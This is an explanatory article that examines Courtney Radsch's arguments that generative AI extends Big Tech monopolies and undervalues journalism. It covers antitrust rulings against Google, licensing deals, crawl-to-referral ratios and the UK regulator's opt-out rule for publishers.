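# Courtney Radsch on AI, Monopoly Power and Journalism

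## Who Courtney Radsch is and why she says AI extends existing monopolies

Courtney Radsch is a journalist and scholar who directs the Center for Media and Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington, D.C. She argues that generative AI, which produces text and images, extends the power of the companies that already dominate search, online advertising and cloud computing. She says these companies build their AI partly from journalism they have not paid for, and that governments should respond with competition law as well as copyright law.

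Radsch's background is in press freedom. According to her Open Markets Institute staff page, *Courtney C. Radsch*, she worked as a journalist in the United States and the Middle East, handled freedom of expression in the Arab region for UNESCO, and led advocacy and communications at the Committee to Protect Journalists. Her 2016 book is about online activism and citizen journalism in Egypt. She has since studied how platforms such as Google and Facebook affect the news business, including as a fellow at UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law and Policy. She is also a nonresident fellow at Brookings.

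Many articles call Radsch director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, which was the center's name when she took the post in June 2023 (*Open Markets Announces Dr. Courtney C. Radsch as Director*, 2023). The Open Markets Institute has since renamed it the Center for Media. The announcement, *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now The Center for Media*, is undated but cites a report the center published in April 2026, so the change must have come that month or later. Radsch explained that when the center began in 2019, the danger came from platforms capturing journalism's revenue and audiences, but that it now runs through every layer of technology, from cloud computing to satellites.

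The Open Markets Institute treats monopoly as a political danger as well as an economic one. American antitrust law has for decades focused mainly on whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for example through higher prices. Barry Lynn, the institute's executive director, also asks who controls the flow of information, and the institute's Center for Media and Digital Governance traces its approach back to the regulation of the telegraph, the telephone and broadcasting. Radsch told Canadian members of parliament that the institute accepts no money from tech giants and that she has never taken their funding for her research. She also gave them the institute's side of Lynn's departure from New America, a think tank with Google funding, saying it had fired him and citing this as an example of how such companies intimidate critics. The institute's *Center for Media and Digital Governance*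 lists the Knight Foundation among the center's funders. The institute is still a campaigning body, and its research is best read as a well-informed case for one side.

Four terms recur in Radsch's argument. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies adapt to many products; ChatGPT runs on one. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies their content for a search engine or an AI system. Referral traffic is the readers who reach a publisher's site through links in search engines, social networks or AI products. Ad tech is the automated systems that publishers use to sell advertising space on their websites and advertisers use to buy it.

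### The argument she put to the Senate

On January 10, 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on AI and the future of journalism. Radsch responded with a written statement for the subcommittee's files, *Submission for the Record* (2024), which her institute's press notice calls "written testimony."

Google, Meta and Amazon reportedly took 74% of the world's digital ad spending in 2021. All three sell their own advertising space, so they compete with newspapers for readers' attention. They also run ad tech that newspapers need to sell their space. Publishers therefore depend for income on companies that would profit if advertisers went elsewhere, and Radsch argues that AI will make this dependence worse.

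Radsch argues that generative AI needs enormous amounts of energy, computing infrastructure and, "most importantly," data. The newest model then behind ChatGPT, her example, reportedly cost more than $100 million to develop and nearly a million dollars a day to run. She concludes that only the most dominant technology corporations, naming Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, can develop and deploy foundation models and supply the cloud computing behind them.

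Radsch also argues that distribution favors these companies. They already own products that billions of people use, such as computer operating systems and smartphone applications, and can quickly add AI to them. A newcomer with an equally good model would have to find its users one at a time. AI therefore becomes "yet another way" for the five to entrench positions they already hold. She then extends the argument to politics. The same companies already decide, through search results and social media feeds, how prominently news appears. If people also get their answers from those companies' AI, control over public information becomes more concentrated, and Radsch doubts that journalism could then stay independent. The submission also asks for changes to copyright law and for labels disclosing what a model was trained on.

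Radsch's argument about distribution could hold even if she were wrong about who is able to build AI models. If Google had no model of its own and rented one from a smaller lab to write the answers at the top of its search page, publishers would be in much the same trouble.

### The precedent of Google's ad tech

Radsch expects AI to develop this way largely because of what happened in online advertising. When she wrote, her account relied partly on allegations that had not been decided in court, because the Justice Department and several states had sued Google over ad tech only the year before. A court has since ruled on those allegations.

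Advertisements usually reach a news site through several pieces of software. The publisher's ad server offers the empty space, an exchange auctions it while the page loads, and advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owns a product at each step: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool AdWords. Google estimates that the exchange technology handles 55 million requests per second.

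In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal district judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized parts of this business. Karina Montoya, who has written with Radsch, describes the findings in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026). Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP, so publishers had to use the ad server to get the full benefit of the exchange. It had also adopted dozens of policies that tilted the auctions. One of them, "Last Look," gave Google's exchange the best rival price before it bid. As a result, Google overcharged publishers and gained control over how they priced their space.

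This is close to what Radsch had described in her submission, but the case examined only Google. She makes the same complaint about Meta and, to a lesser degree, Amazon.

As a remedy, the plaintiffs wanted Google to sell both AdX and DFP, but Brinkema refused on September 2, 2026. In the full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed," as TechSpot reported in *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She thought a breakup would be too complex, accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in tying cases, and faulted the plaintiffs for having no committed buyer. Potential buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which Montoya considers normal for any acquisition.

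Brinkema ordered changes in conduct instead. Google must make AdX and DFP work with competing products, including the open-source bidding software Prebid, and share auction data with rivals. AdWords may no longer steer bids toward Google's own exchange unless the advertiser's goals call for it. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. The judge left DV360, the tool that large advertisers use, out of the order and rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation.

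The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless called the outcome "substantial relief" and pointed out that Brinkema had rejected Google's claim that ending a monopoly is not a proper goal in such a case. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, Macpherson (2026), policy director at the public-interest group Public Knowledge, expects Google's dominance to continue. The European Commission took a harder line on the same conduct. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the Commission holds that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem.

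The litigation is not over. By late October, Google's appeal had become an issue in a separate New York case. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers urged the judge there not to postpone their trial against the company, Law360 reported in *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Both sides have also appealed in the older case over Google's search monopoly, in which another judge declined in 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. They asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

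In her decision, Judge Brinkema treated AI as a possible threat to Google's position, whereas Radsch sees it as extending that position. Brinkema acknowledged that AI had changed ad tech less than search, but she worried that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" might overtake a long effort to dismantle Google's business. Investors seem to lean toward Radsch's expectation. Shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 45% in the year after the search ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). The rise is weak evidence of monopoly, since shares can also rise because a company makes better products, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is about to push Google aside.

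### Can only the largest companies build AI?

The claim that only the dominant corporations can develop foundation models has held up worse than anything else in the submission. It already fit the facts poorly in January 2024. The expensive model Radsch used as her example belonged to OpenAI, which is not one of her five companies, while Apple, which is, was only then moving resources from its driverless car project into AI. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google is on her list.

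Other developers are not far behind with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) describes it as a "strategic shock" that later Chinese releases have reinforced. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026.

*The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities* (2024) disputes the claim, arguing that no substantive evidence shows models concentrating in the hands of a few platforms and that thousands of open and closed models compete. The number of models proves little by itself, because nearly everyone could still be using the same three. The better argument against Radsch is that, as of 2026, companies outside her list have reached the front of the field.

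It is unclear how independent OpenAI and Anthropic are of the five companies Radsch names. Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI and has built OpenAI's technology into its own products, and Amazon has a partnership with Anthropic. Both labs need vast computing power, and the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, found that the largest cloud providers dominated the supply of computing power. Several of those providers had begun designing chips, while chipmakers had moved into cloud services. Open weights do not remove this dependence, because anyone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. Nvidia, the most important chipmaker, is also missing from Radsch's list, so the list is incomplete here too.

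She also put data ahead of every other input, but opinion is divided on this. The International Center for Law and Economics is skeptical, noting that critics once made similar claims of "data dominance" about Facebook, Amazon and Uber. The European think tank cep judges that worries about training data have grown only moderately. The growing number of exclusive deals between AI labs and publishers adds to these worries, while collective licensing and synthetic data, which models generate, reduce them.

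The same assessment raises more concern about large companies adding generative AI to their existing products, and about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. This supports what Radsch wrote about distribution. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from her institute, the Open Markets Institute, has since warned that agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. Google is the clearest example of the concern, since it can show AI answers to people who came to search, and for years it used one crawler for both search and AI answers.

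A revised version of her claim would be that several companies can build a leading model, but most of them rent computing power from a few suppliers and compete for users against firms that own the search engine or the operating system. I find no reason in the record of 2026 to reject that version, and it is enough to support most of her later argument.

### Her structural remedies

Radsch wants governments to change the industry's structure as well as police its conduct. *AI and Market Concentration*, which she wrote with von Thun and Nie, two colleagues at the institute, calls for stricter control of mergers and partnerships, forced sales to break up monopolies, interoperability between foundation models, and the regulation of cloud computing as a public utility. Much of this targets vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of a business, such as the data centers,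 the model and the search engine that delivers its answers. Radsch has separately called for the breakup of Google.

Merger control would let authorities block deals before a dominant firm absorbs a rival, but large companies often invest in AI labs without buying them. Britain's competition authority looked at Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in 2024 and closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had gained "material influence." According to the AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, the authority had no power to intervene because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies together did not reach a 25% share of supply. New thresholds could give it that power. *Competition Notions in the World of AI* raises a deeper objection, arguing that such partnerships often help competition because they give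 small developers the computing power and capital they lack. This is a problem for Radsch's position, because the labs that have done most to challenge the giants relied on the kind of deal she would have regulators scrutinize and sometimes stop. The same work accepts that partnerships can also reduce rivalry, which is a reason to judge them case by case.

American agencies have failed in court in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Competition investigations are also slow, commonly taking three to five years, and cep warns that the lead in AI can change hands several times in that period. cep would prefer monthly market assessments and faster reviews of major partnerships.

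The case for breakups rests on distrust of orders that only restrict a company's conduct. Justice Department lawyers told Brinkema that Google could keep manipulating its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect," and the plaintiffs presented evidence that whenever Google dropped a policy its customers disliked, it found a new way to favor itself. If that is right, a regulator enforcing a conduct order would probably fail to keep up with Google, while a sale would remove its motive to favor itself.

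Treating the cloud as a utility would not change who owns it. A company such as Amazon or Microsoft would have to offer computing power on fair, open and equal terms, even to labs that compete with its own AI, much as telephone companies had to carry everyone's calls. This proposal fits the dependence that still exists in 2026 better than her other structural proposals do. The usual objection to utility regulation is that it weakens the incentive to build, which matters in an industry short of data centers. Someone would also have to decide what equal terms mean when chips are scarce and every lab wants to be served first. The ad tech order will provide some early evidence on whether such duties work, because it requires Google to deal with rival exchanges on the same terms as its own, under a monitor, for six years.

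## What journalism is worth to AI, and what publishers get back

To work out how much AI companies should pay for journalism, publishers have usually started from the readers they lose to search engines and social media. In a May 2024 brief, *What is the Value of Journalism to AI?*, Radsch proposed starting from what news contributes to an AI system. She found contributions at three stages: building a foundation model, improving it, and using it to answer questions.

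### Three stages of value

News makes up much of the text used to train foundation models. According to Radsch, five of the ten largest sources in a Google dataset that both Google and Meta have used for training are news sites. For training, publishers can mainly sell their archives, along with translations and metadata such as dates and subject labels. She suggests that a training license could cost a commercial AI firm more than on-demand access to articles.

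Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, better-chosen set of material. Quality matters more than volume at this stage, and edited articles are well suited to tasks such as summarizing. Radsch thinks publishers should set separate fees for this use and vary them by type of material. She adds that journalists who use AI tools at work also contribute, since their prompts can help improve the product, and she doubts that any publisher has negotiated payment for this.

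The third stage is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model fetches outside documents, such as news articles, and uses them to write its answer. Breaking news and local reporting matter most here because the model's training data is always somewhat out of date. Older articles are useful too. Miso.ai, a startup that makes an answer tool, found that 80% of its answers relied on material more than 30 days old. For this stage, Radsch proposes an auction modeled on online advertising, in which a search company might bid for breaking news or for local news from one region. She wants the auction kept separate from the companies that run ad tech today, which seems wise given what the court found about Google's auctions.

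A single story tends to pass through these stages in the opposite order. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch imagines a small-town reporter who finishes a story about the local school board one evening. By morning an AI system has crawled it and used its facts to answer someone's question, and nobody has visited the newspaper's site. If the board had voted to close a school, the same story could supply background months later when a parent asks why the bus routes changed. A developer might pair the article with its headline to teach a model to summarize. Eventually a crawler could add it to the training data for a new foundation model, as a few hundred words among trillions.

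A single news story is worth very little as training data. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, puts the contribution of any one work to a training dataset at approximately zero, and estimates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. But a newspaper's report on a vote is much harder to replace the next morning, when that newspaper may be the only outlet with the story.

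Even then, the newspaper would not earn much. Radsch cites an estimate that Google must keep the cost of an AI-written search answer well under half a cent for search to stay profitable. If residents asked 10,000 questions about the school board in a year and Google paid a full half-cent for each, the newspaper would receive $50. It is also unclear what the newspaper would be selling. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, a 2026 paper on pricing news in AI answers, argues that charging by the article or web page no longer makes sense because people who read AI answers are not consuming articles or pages.

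Radsch objects to pricing retrieval alone. In her Brookings commentary, she argues that RAG would be useless without a trained model, and that publishers helped to build that model without being asked. She is right that the product needs both, but that does not settle how to divide the money. If each publisher were paid for what its own archive adds, it would get very little, because removing one newspaper from the training data would change almost nothing. Publishers would get far more if they shared in the value of news as a whole, since removing all journalism might seriously damage the model. Measurement cannot settle which rule to use, so the outcome depends on bargaining or law.

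### Two attempts at a price

Radsch looked to Reddit for a market price. In February 2024 the discussion site agreed to let Google train its models on Reddit content, for about $60 million a year according to a single source in Reuters' *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say* (2024). Radsch compared that sum with Reddit's 50 million daily users and reported a value of about 83 cents per user per year.

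The division gives $1.20. She probably inverted the fraction, since 50 divided by 60 is 0.83. Her user count was also too low. Reddit averaged 73.1 million daily visitors in the last quarter of 2023, according to Fortune (2024), which works out to 82 cents each. The two mistakes almost cancel out, so her published figure is off by only about a penny.

Even the correct figure is a poor guide to the price of news. Reddit's users write the posts that Google wants, but a newspaper's readers write almost none of what it publishes. The figure also changes for reasons unrelated to the text. Reddit has since grown to 130.3 million daily users, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*, so the same $60 million would now come to 46 cents per user. At 82 cents per reader, a local newspaper with 5,000 daily readers would get $4,100 a year, about a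 month of a reporter's pay.

The Reddit deal shows that Google would pay tens of millions of dollars for continuing access to human writing. Radsch notes that the deal also tied Reddit to Google's cloud AI service, so the price was not for text alone. She thinks journalism could be worth far more because it is more accurate. Accuracy may well raise the price, but Reddit also controlled a very large supply that nobody else could sell, whereas most national news appears in several places at once.

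*Paying for News*, a 2023 paper on search and social media by Holder, Tabakovic and colleagues, contains a much larger number. They estimated that Google and Meta would owe US publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year if Congress passed a bill to make them negotiate. The researchers worked out how much of the two companies' revenue came from news and gave publishers half, a split based on existing agreements, as MediaPost reported. The publishers' share came to 17.5% of Google's search revenue and 6.6% of Meta's, according to Luhn, in *UH Finance Expert Estimates Tech Giants Google and Meta Owe News Publishers*.

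Publishers have obtained much less where such a law exists. MediaPost put payments under Australia's bargaining code at about US$140 million a year, which would be less than $2 billion if scaled to the American population. The $14 billion figure is best read as one view of a fair share. It predates the spread of AI answers, so it does not directly measure what AI companies owe.

### How many readers come back

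For most of the web's history, publishers let search engines copy their pages in exchange for readers, who brought in advertising and subscription revenue. Radsch tracks the decline of this exchange by counting crawls per referral, the number of pages a company copies for each reader it sends back. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), she put Google's ratio at 2 to 1 when the company started and 13 or 16 to 1 now. She gave 369 to 1 for the AI search company Perplexity and as much as 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic.

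The 2 to 1 figure seems to describe a later period than she says. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told CNBC in May 2025 that this had been Google's ratio a decade earlier, according to PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio*. That would be around 2015, long after Google's start. Prince said the ratio had since reached 15 to 1, which is close to Radsch's current figure. Cloudflare's published data show a lower ratio of 5.4 to 1 in July 2025, after it ranged from 3.8 to 22.5 earlier that year, and PPC Land gives roughly five to one for 2026. Cloudflare has never reconciled the two sets of numbers. If the lower set is right, Google's terms have worsened by a factor of about two and a half since Prince's baseline, not seven or eight.

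Radsch's figure for Anthropic is close to one that Cloudflare published for a single week in June 2025. In *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, Belson and Rhea divided the number of pages each company's crawlers requested by the number of visits that arrived with a label naming that company's site. Anthropic's ratio was 70,900 to 1. The ratio is unstable, and Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* shows it falling from about 286,000 to 1 in January 2025 to 38,000 to 1 in July. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare linked the fall to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gaining web search with clickable citations. In July 2026, a new Cloudflare dashboard that counts referrals differently showed ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000 across AI companies.

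These ratios probably make the exchange look worse than it is. Belson and Rhea warn that visits from Claude's app aren't labelled as coming from it, and they believe the same is true of other AI apps, so some referrals go uncounted. Most AI crawling in 2025 was also for training, which cannot send readers to publishers. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them.

The number of readers AI products send to publishers is a simpler measure, and here the evidence supports Radsch. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) summarizes Open Markets Institute figures showing that AI products supplied 0.04% of external referral traffic. The analytics company Chartbeat, which tracks thousands of client websites, put chatbots at under 1% of publishers' referrals. Price also reports that click-through rates from AI products fell during 2025, from 8.8% to 1.3%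 for publishers with licensing deals and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without.

Radsch also accepted a figure, which she attributed to industry estimates, of $2 billion a year in lost publisher revenue. The number matches a 2024 forecast by Raptive, which sells advertising for about 5,000 independent websites. Raptive assumed that Google's AI summaries might cut visits by up to 25%, and one of its executives soon called the estimate possibly "very low end," according to Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google's AI-generated search results*. If Radsch's figure comes from this forecast, it is a prediction about web publishing in general, not a measured loss to journalism.

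Better evidence has since come from Chartbeat, which found that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Over two years, search referrals fell 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Total page views fell only 6% from 2024 to 2025, partly because more readers came directly or through email and apps. Large publishers have been better at attracting these readers, so the average doesn't show how a paper like the one covering the school board is doing.

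An experiment can separate the effect of AI from other causes in a way that Chartbeat's figures cannot. Researchers had participants install a browser extension that showed some of them Google results with AI summaries and others the same results without them. Where the summaries appeared, clicks to other websites fell by roughly 39.8% over two weeks, according to the Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*.

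### Does AI need journalists more than they need AI?

Radsch nevertheless thinks publishers are in a stronger position than they realize. According to the Open Markets Institute's *AI Needs Us More Than We Need It*, she argued in the Washington Monthly in October 2024 that AI models become useless without a constant supply of human-made information. Her premises are that models need fresh human reporting, that training on AI output degrades them, and that unpaid use shrinks the supply of human work.

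AI systems need fresh reporting because even a very capable model can't report how the school board voted last night unless someone recorded it. That person doesn't have to be a journalist, since many boards publish minutes or video that an AI system could use. But minutes rarely explain why a member changed sides, and they leave out whatever the board would prefer not to discuss.

The worry about training on AI output rests largely on Shumailov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the cycle. The models got worse with each round, but the damage was minor when the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in every round. Communications of the ACM's *Will AI Destroy the World Wide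 Web* quotes their conclusion that indiscriminate use of AI-generated text in training causes "irreversible defects," with the less common kinds of content disappearing. It also cites a later reply that models need not collapse if developers add AI-generated text to human text instead of replacing human text with it.

This weakens Radsch's argument considerably. She says in her brief that collapse is "not a theoretical risk" and cites a Europol estimate that more than 90% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2026. But collapse depends on what developers train on rather than what is online, and they already filter web data for quality and can keep the human writing they have. The experiment also shows a need for human text in general, which Wikipedia met without any newspaper text. Timeliness is the better argument for journalism, because an old archive can protect a model from collapse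 but contains nothing about last night's vote.

Radsch calls the third premise "content cannibalization," in which AI products take the readers who pay for the work those products depend on. Chan (2026) models this idea formally in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In the model, an AI platform decides how many of its users to send to publishers. Those visits finance future articles and show which sources people find useful. If the platform does not bear the full cost of losing future articles, it keeps too many users for itself. Information that is expensive to produce can then become "subcritical," meaning it no longer sustains its own production. Conventional search also gets worse, because fewer visits leave less evidence of quality, which pushes even more people toward AI.

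In Chan's model, the web can decline even when the AI is accurate and everyone acts sensibly. The proposed remedies include royalties to make up for lost visitors and extra payment for "keystone" topics. The model is theoretical, so it shows how a collapse could happen but not whether one has begun. In *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, Krasowski (2026) models an offsetting effect: although AI draws readers away, it also makes content cheaper to produce. For example, AI can transcribe a three-hour board meeting for a reporter, but someone still has to notice anything unusual in it.

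The historical record does not isolate AI's effect either. By Radsch's own account, the United States lost a third of its newspapers and two-thirds of its newspaper journalists over nearly two decades, most of which passed before ChatGPT existed. AI therefore did not start the decline, though it may be speeding it up.

Even if all three premises were true, they would describe what AI companies need from journalists as a group. One newspaper that withholds its work deprives an AI company of a few answers, and may hurt itself more. PPC Land reports on a Rutgers and Wharton study in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. AI companies can also choose whom to pay. OpenAI appeared to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have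 been picking one of two options*.

Cloudflare partly disagrees. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, write that publishers who controlled access to their pages created scarcity and won better deals. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but concede that licensing is unlikely to replace the revenue publishers have lost. Their account is more convincing for a large publisher with a distinctive archive than for a small-town paper.

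*Market Design for AI* (2026) presents a model in which creators with individual rights cannot overcome an AI company's market power, but an intermediary negotiating for all of them can win a share of the value they create. The result assumes that the intermediary has full information, which publishers lack today. Radsch also favors collective bargaining, and says individual contracts are mostly out of reach for all but the largest publishers. But a collective would have to keep its members from making separate deals, and the more publishers withhold their work, the more an AI company would pay the first one to make such a deal.

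## Who controls the market for licensing news to AI companies

Publishers that want AI companies to pay them, whether they bargain alone or together, have to sell in a market that has mostly formed since 2023. Radsch and Karina Montoya mapped this market in *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, which the Open Markets Institute published in April 2026. They drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, other creators and licensing startups, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that the research began about two years earlier, and that her center regularly brought publishers together with the startups' founders. The institute does not list AI developers among the people consulted, so the research probably gives a better picture of how publishers sell than of how AI companies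 buy.

### Private deals, marketplaces and the unpaid majority

Radsch and Montoya divide the market into three tiers: private deals between large companies, marketplaces run by intermediaries, and the majority of publishers, which receive nothing.

The private deals involve the most money. OpenAI has signed about 35 publishers, and Perplexity's program includes about 20 outlets, according to Price. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth $250 million. Amazon reportedly agreed to pay the New York Times about $20 million a year, and People Inc. gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI. Thomson Reuters reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue. Most contracts are confidential, so a publisher entering talks knows little about what others received.

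Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell how big the market is. Even if Thomson Reuters earned its $33 million in a single year, the four sums above come to only about $119 million a year. Kohl's *On Neutral Ground* gives an estimate of $2.9 billion for the licensing fees that AI companies committed in 2025. Some of the gap may come from counting several years of payments at once.

Radsch argues that even publishers with deals are losing ground. At Brookings she writes that they once had a large advantage in how often AI users clicked through to their sites, but that this "deal premium" had "essentially evaporated" by late 2025. Click-through rates reported by Price show that the advantage shrank from 8 percentage points to about 1 during 2025. But AI users were still nearly five times as likely to click through to a publisher with a deal as to one without, down from 11 times at the start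 of the year. It is also unclear how much of the advantage the deals caused, because AI companies mostly sign well-known publishers, whose links people may be more willing to click anyway.

Radsch attributes the absence of local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and Indigenous media, and most non-English publishers from licensing deals to the distribution of market power. Sag argues instead that, at least for training, a license is worth negotiating only with someone who holds clear rights to a very large collection, and few such owners exist. On this view, a small newspaper would go unpaid even if 50 AI companies were competing for news, because the contract would cost more than the text is worth. Radsch's own evidence partly supports him. She told The Capitol Forum that OpenAI has only a couple of people making deals with publishers, and that private contracts cannot cover every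 publisher and every AI company. Sag's explanation is weaker for AI answers about current events, where he accepts a plausible case for licensing work that the system quotes or closely paraphrases.

Licensing can also concentrate power among the buyers. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that AI companies must now compete for training data before they can compete with their models, which favors firms that already have users, money and unique data. Radsch shares this concern, saying that smaller developers cannot take on the legal risk of using unlicensed work, while Microsoft and Google can promise to cover their customers' legal costs. But the companies best able to pay publishers well are also the ones whose power she wants to reduce. She suggests heavier obligations for companies above a certain size, as the European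 Union does for very large online platforms.

### The double bind

Publishers that lose readers to AI products need licensing income to compensate. Radsch argues that the companies taking those readers also increasingly control the licensing markets, and she calls this the double bind. She names Google and Microsoft as the companies doing both. In her view, their size, data and influence over technical standards are enough to give them control, even without bad intentions or exclusive contracts.

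Neither company fits this description perfectly. Google clearly takes readers from publishers, since by Radsch's figures it controls about 85% of search traffic, but Microsoft owns the marketplace she describes and can have caused only a small part of the loss. Google comes closer to the double bind when it pays publishers directly. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that publishers with new Google deals cannot opt out of AI indexing. These publishers are taking money from the company that is reducing their traffic.

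The double bind describes large and medium-sized publishers better than the small local newspapers Radsch worries about most. A small-town newspaper also needs to stay visible on Google, but it has no licensing income to become dependent on. Microsoft's marketplace opened with eight invited publishers, probably not including any local weeklies. Small newspapers are losing readers, and no one has offered to compensate them for the loss.

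### How Google ties search to AI

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, copies web pages for the search index. Google has also used those copies for AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results, and for AI Mode, which answers questions more like a chatbot. A control called Google-Extended let publishers withhold their work from Google's AI products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant, but not from the AI answers within search. A publisher could keep its articles out of those answers by blocking Googlebot, but that would also remove the articles from ordinary search results.

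American courts have not yet changed this arrangement. Judge Amit Mehta's 2025 order in the Google search monopoly case barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini, and required it to share some search data with rivals. The order did not require Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products while staying in search. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that she was shocked by the decision and suspected that Mehta did not want to get into debates about AI innovation. The publisher Penske is pursuing its own case against Google.

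Britain has gone further. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on June 3, requires Google to let publishers withhold their work from AI answers in search and from its other generative AI products. The opt-out covers training, including fine-tuning, and "grounding," the CMA's term for using fetched pages to write an answer. Google may not lower a site's ordinary ranking for opting out, in Britain or elsewhere. It must also credit publishers clearly and give them data on how people engage with their work in AI answers.

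The rule does not require Google to remove work that its models have already learned from, and Google may still use a withheld article if the text appears in an open-source dataset. Most of the obligations came into force on December 3, 2026, and will last until October 10, 2030, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* (2026). The CMA gave Google nine months from June 2026, until March 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages. Radsch gave a later deadline in *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab* (2026) because she counted the nine months from December.

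In her Brookings essay of June 9, Radsch wrote that publishers had "no way to opt out without also harming one's search visibility." This was still broadly true because the British rule had not taken effect, but she had praised the rule's ban on retaliation four days earlier and did not mention it in the essay. Her statement no longer holds for AI answers shown to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. Google also plans to offer the opt-out controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). Outside Britain, publishers would rely on Google's own policy, which it could change.

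A publisher that opts out of Google's AI features can lose readers even if it keeps its search ranking. Google says sites that opt out will get no traffic from those features, as City AM's *Google hit with UK-first AI crackdown over publisher content* reports. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can summarize a competitor's article instead, and the summary will still appear above the newspaper's link. The experiment that found a 40% drop in clicks removed all the summaries, so it does not show that a single publisher could recover those clicks by opting out. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* describes publishers as hesitant, and one source expects careful evaluation and probably some testing before any decision.

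The opt-out is most useful to a publisher with a story nobody else has. If the newspaper were the only outlet at the school board meeting, Google would have no other article to summarize. Control over individual pages would let the newspaper withhold that report while leaving its football scores available. But someone in a very small newsroom would have to make that choice every evening, and a competitor could still rewrite the story.

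Publishers told the CMA that opting out would not get them a fair price, and some asked it to speed up work on payment terms. The CMA replied that it would monitor their bargaining power and take further measures if necessary. Radsch called the rule "a meaningful first step" in the Open Markets Institute's *UK Publisher Protections a First in Holding Google Accountable*. She has since argued for opt-in consent in place of what the Open Markets Institute calls "weak publisher-by-publisher opt-outs." An opt-in rule would help small publishers in particular, because Google would have to ask before using their work even if they had never changed their settings.

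Many publishers had wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. The regulator thought this would work about as well as the new controls but cost more. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would also add to the load on websites. Cloudflare, which also asked for separate crawlers, had a commercial reason to want them. Its tools can block or charge a crawler, but they cannot allow a Googlebot visit for search while blocking its use for AI.

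Other regulators have not yet reached a decision. The European Commission is investigating whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI services without appropriate compensation. Brazil's competition authority voted unanimously in April 2026 to deepen its inquiry, rejecting a recommendation to close it. Radsch's center had asked for the case to be reopened. The case began as a dispute about the short extracts Google shows in search results, and Radsch writes that the authority now considers AI Overviews more serious.

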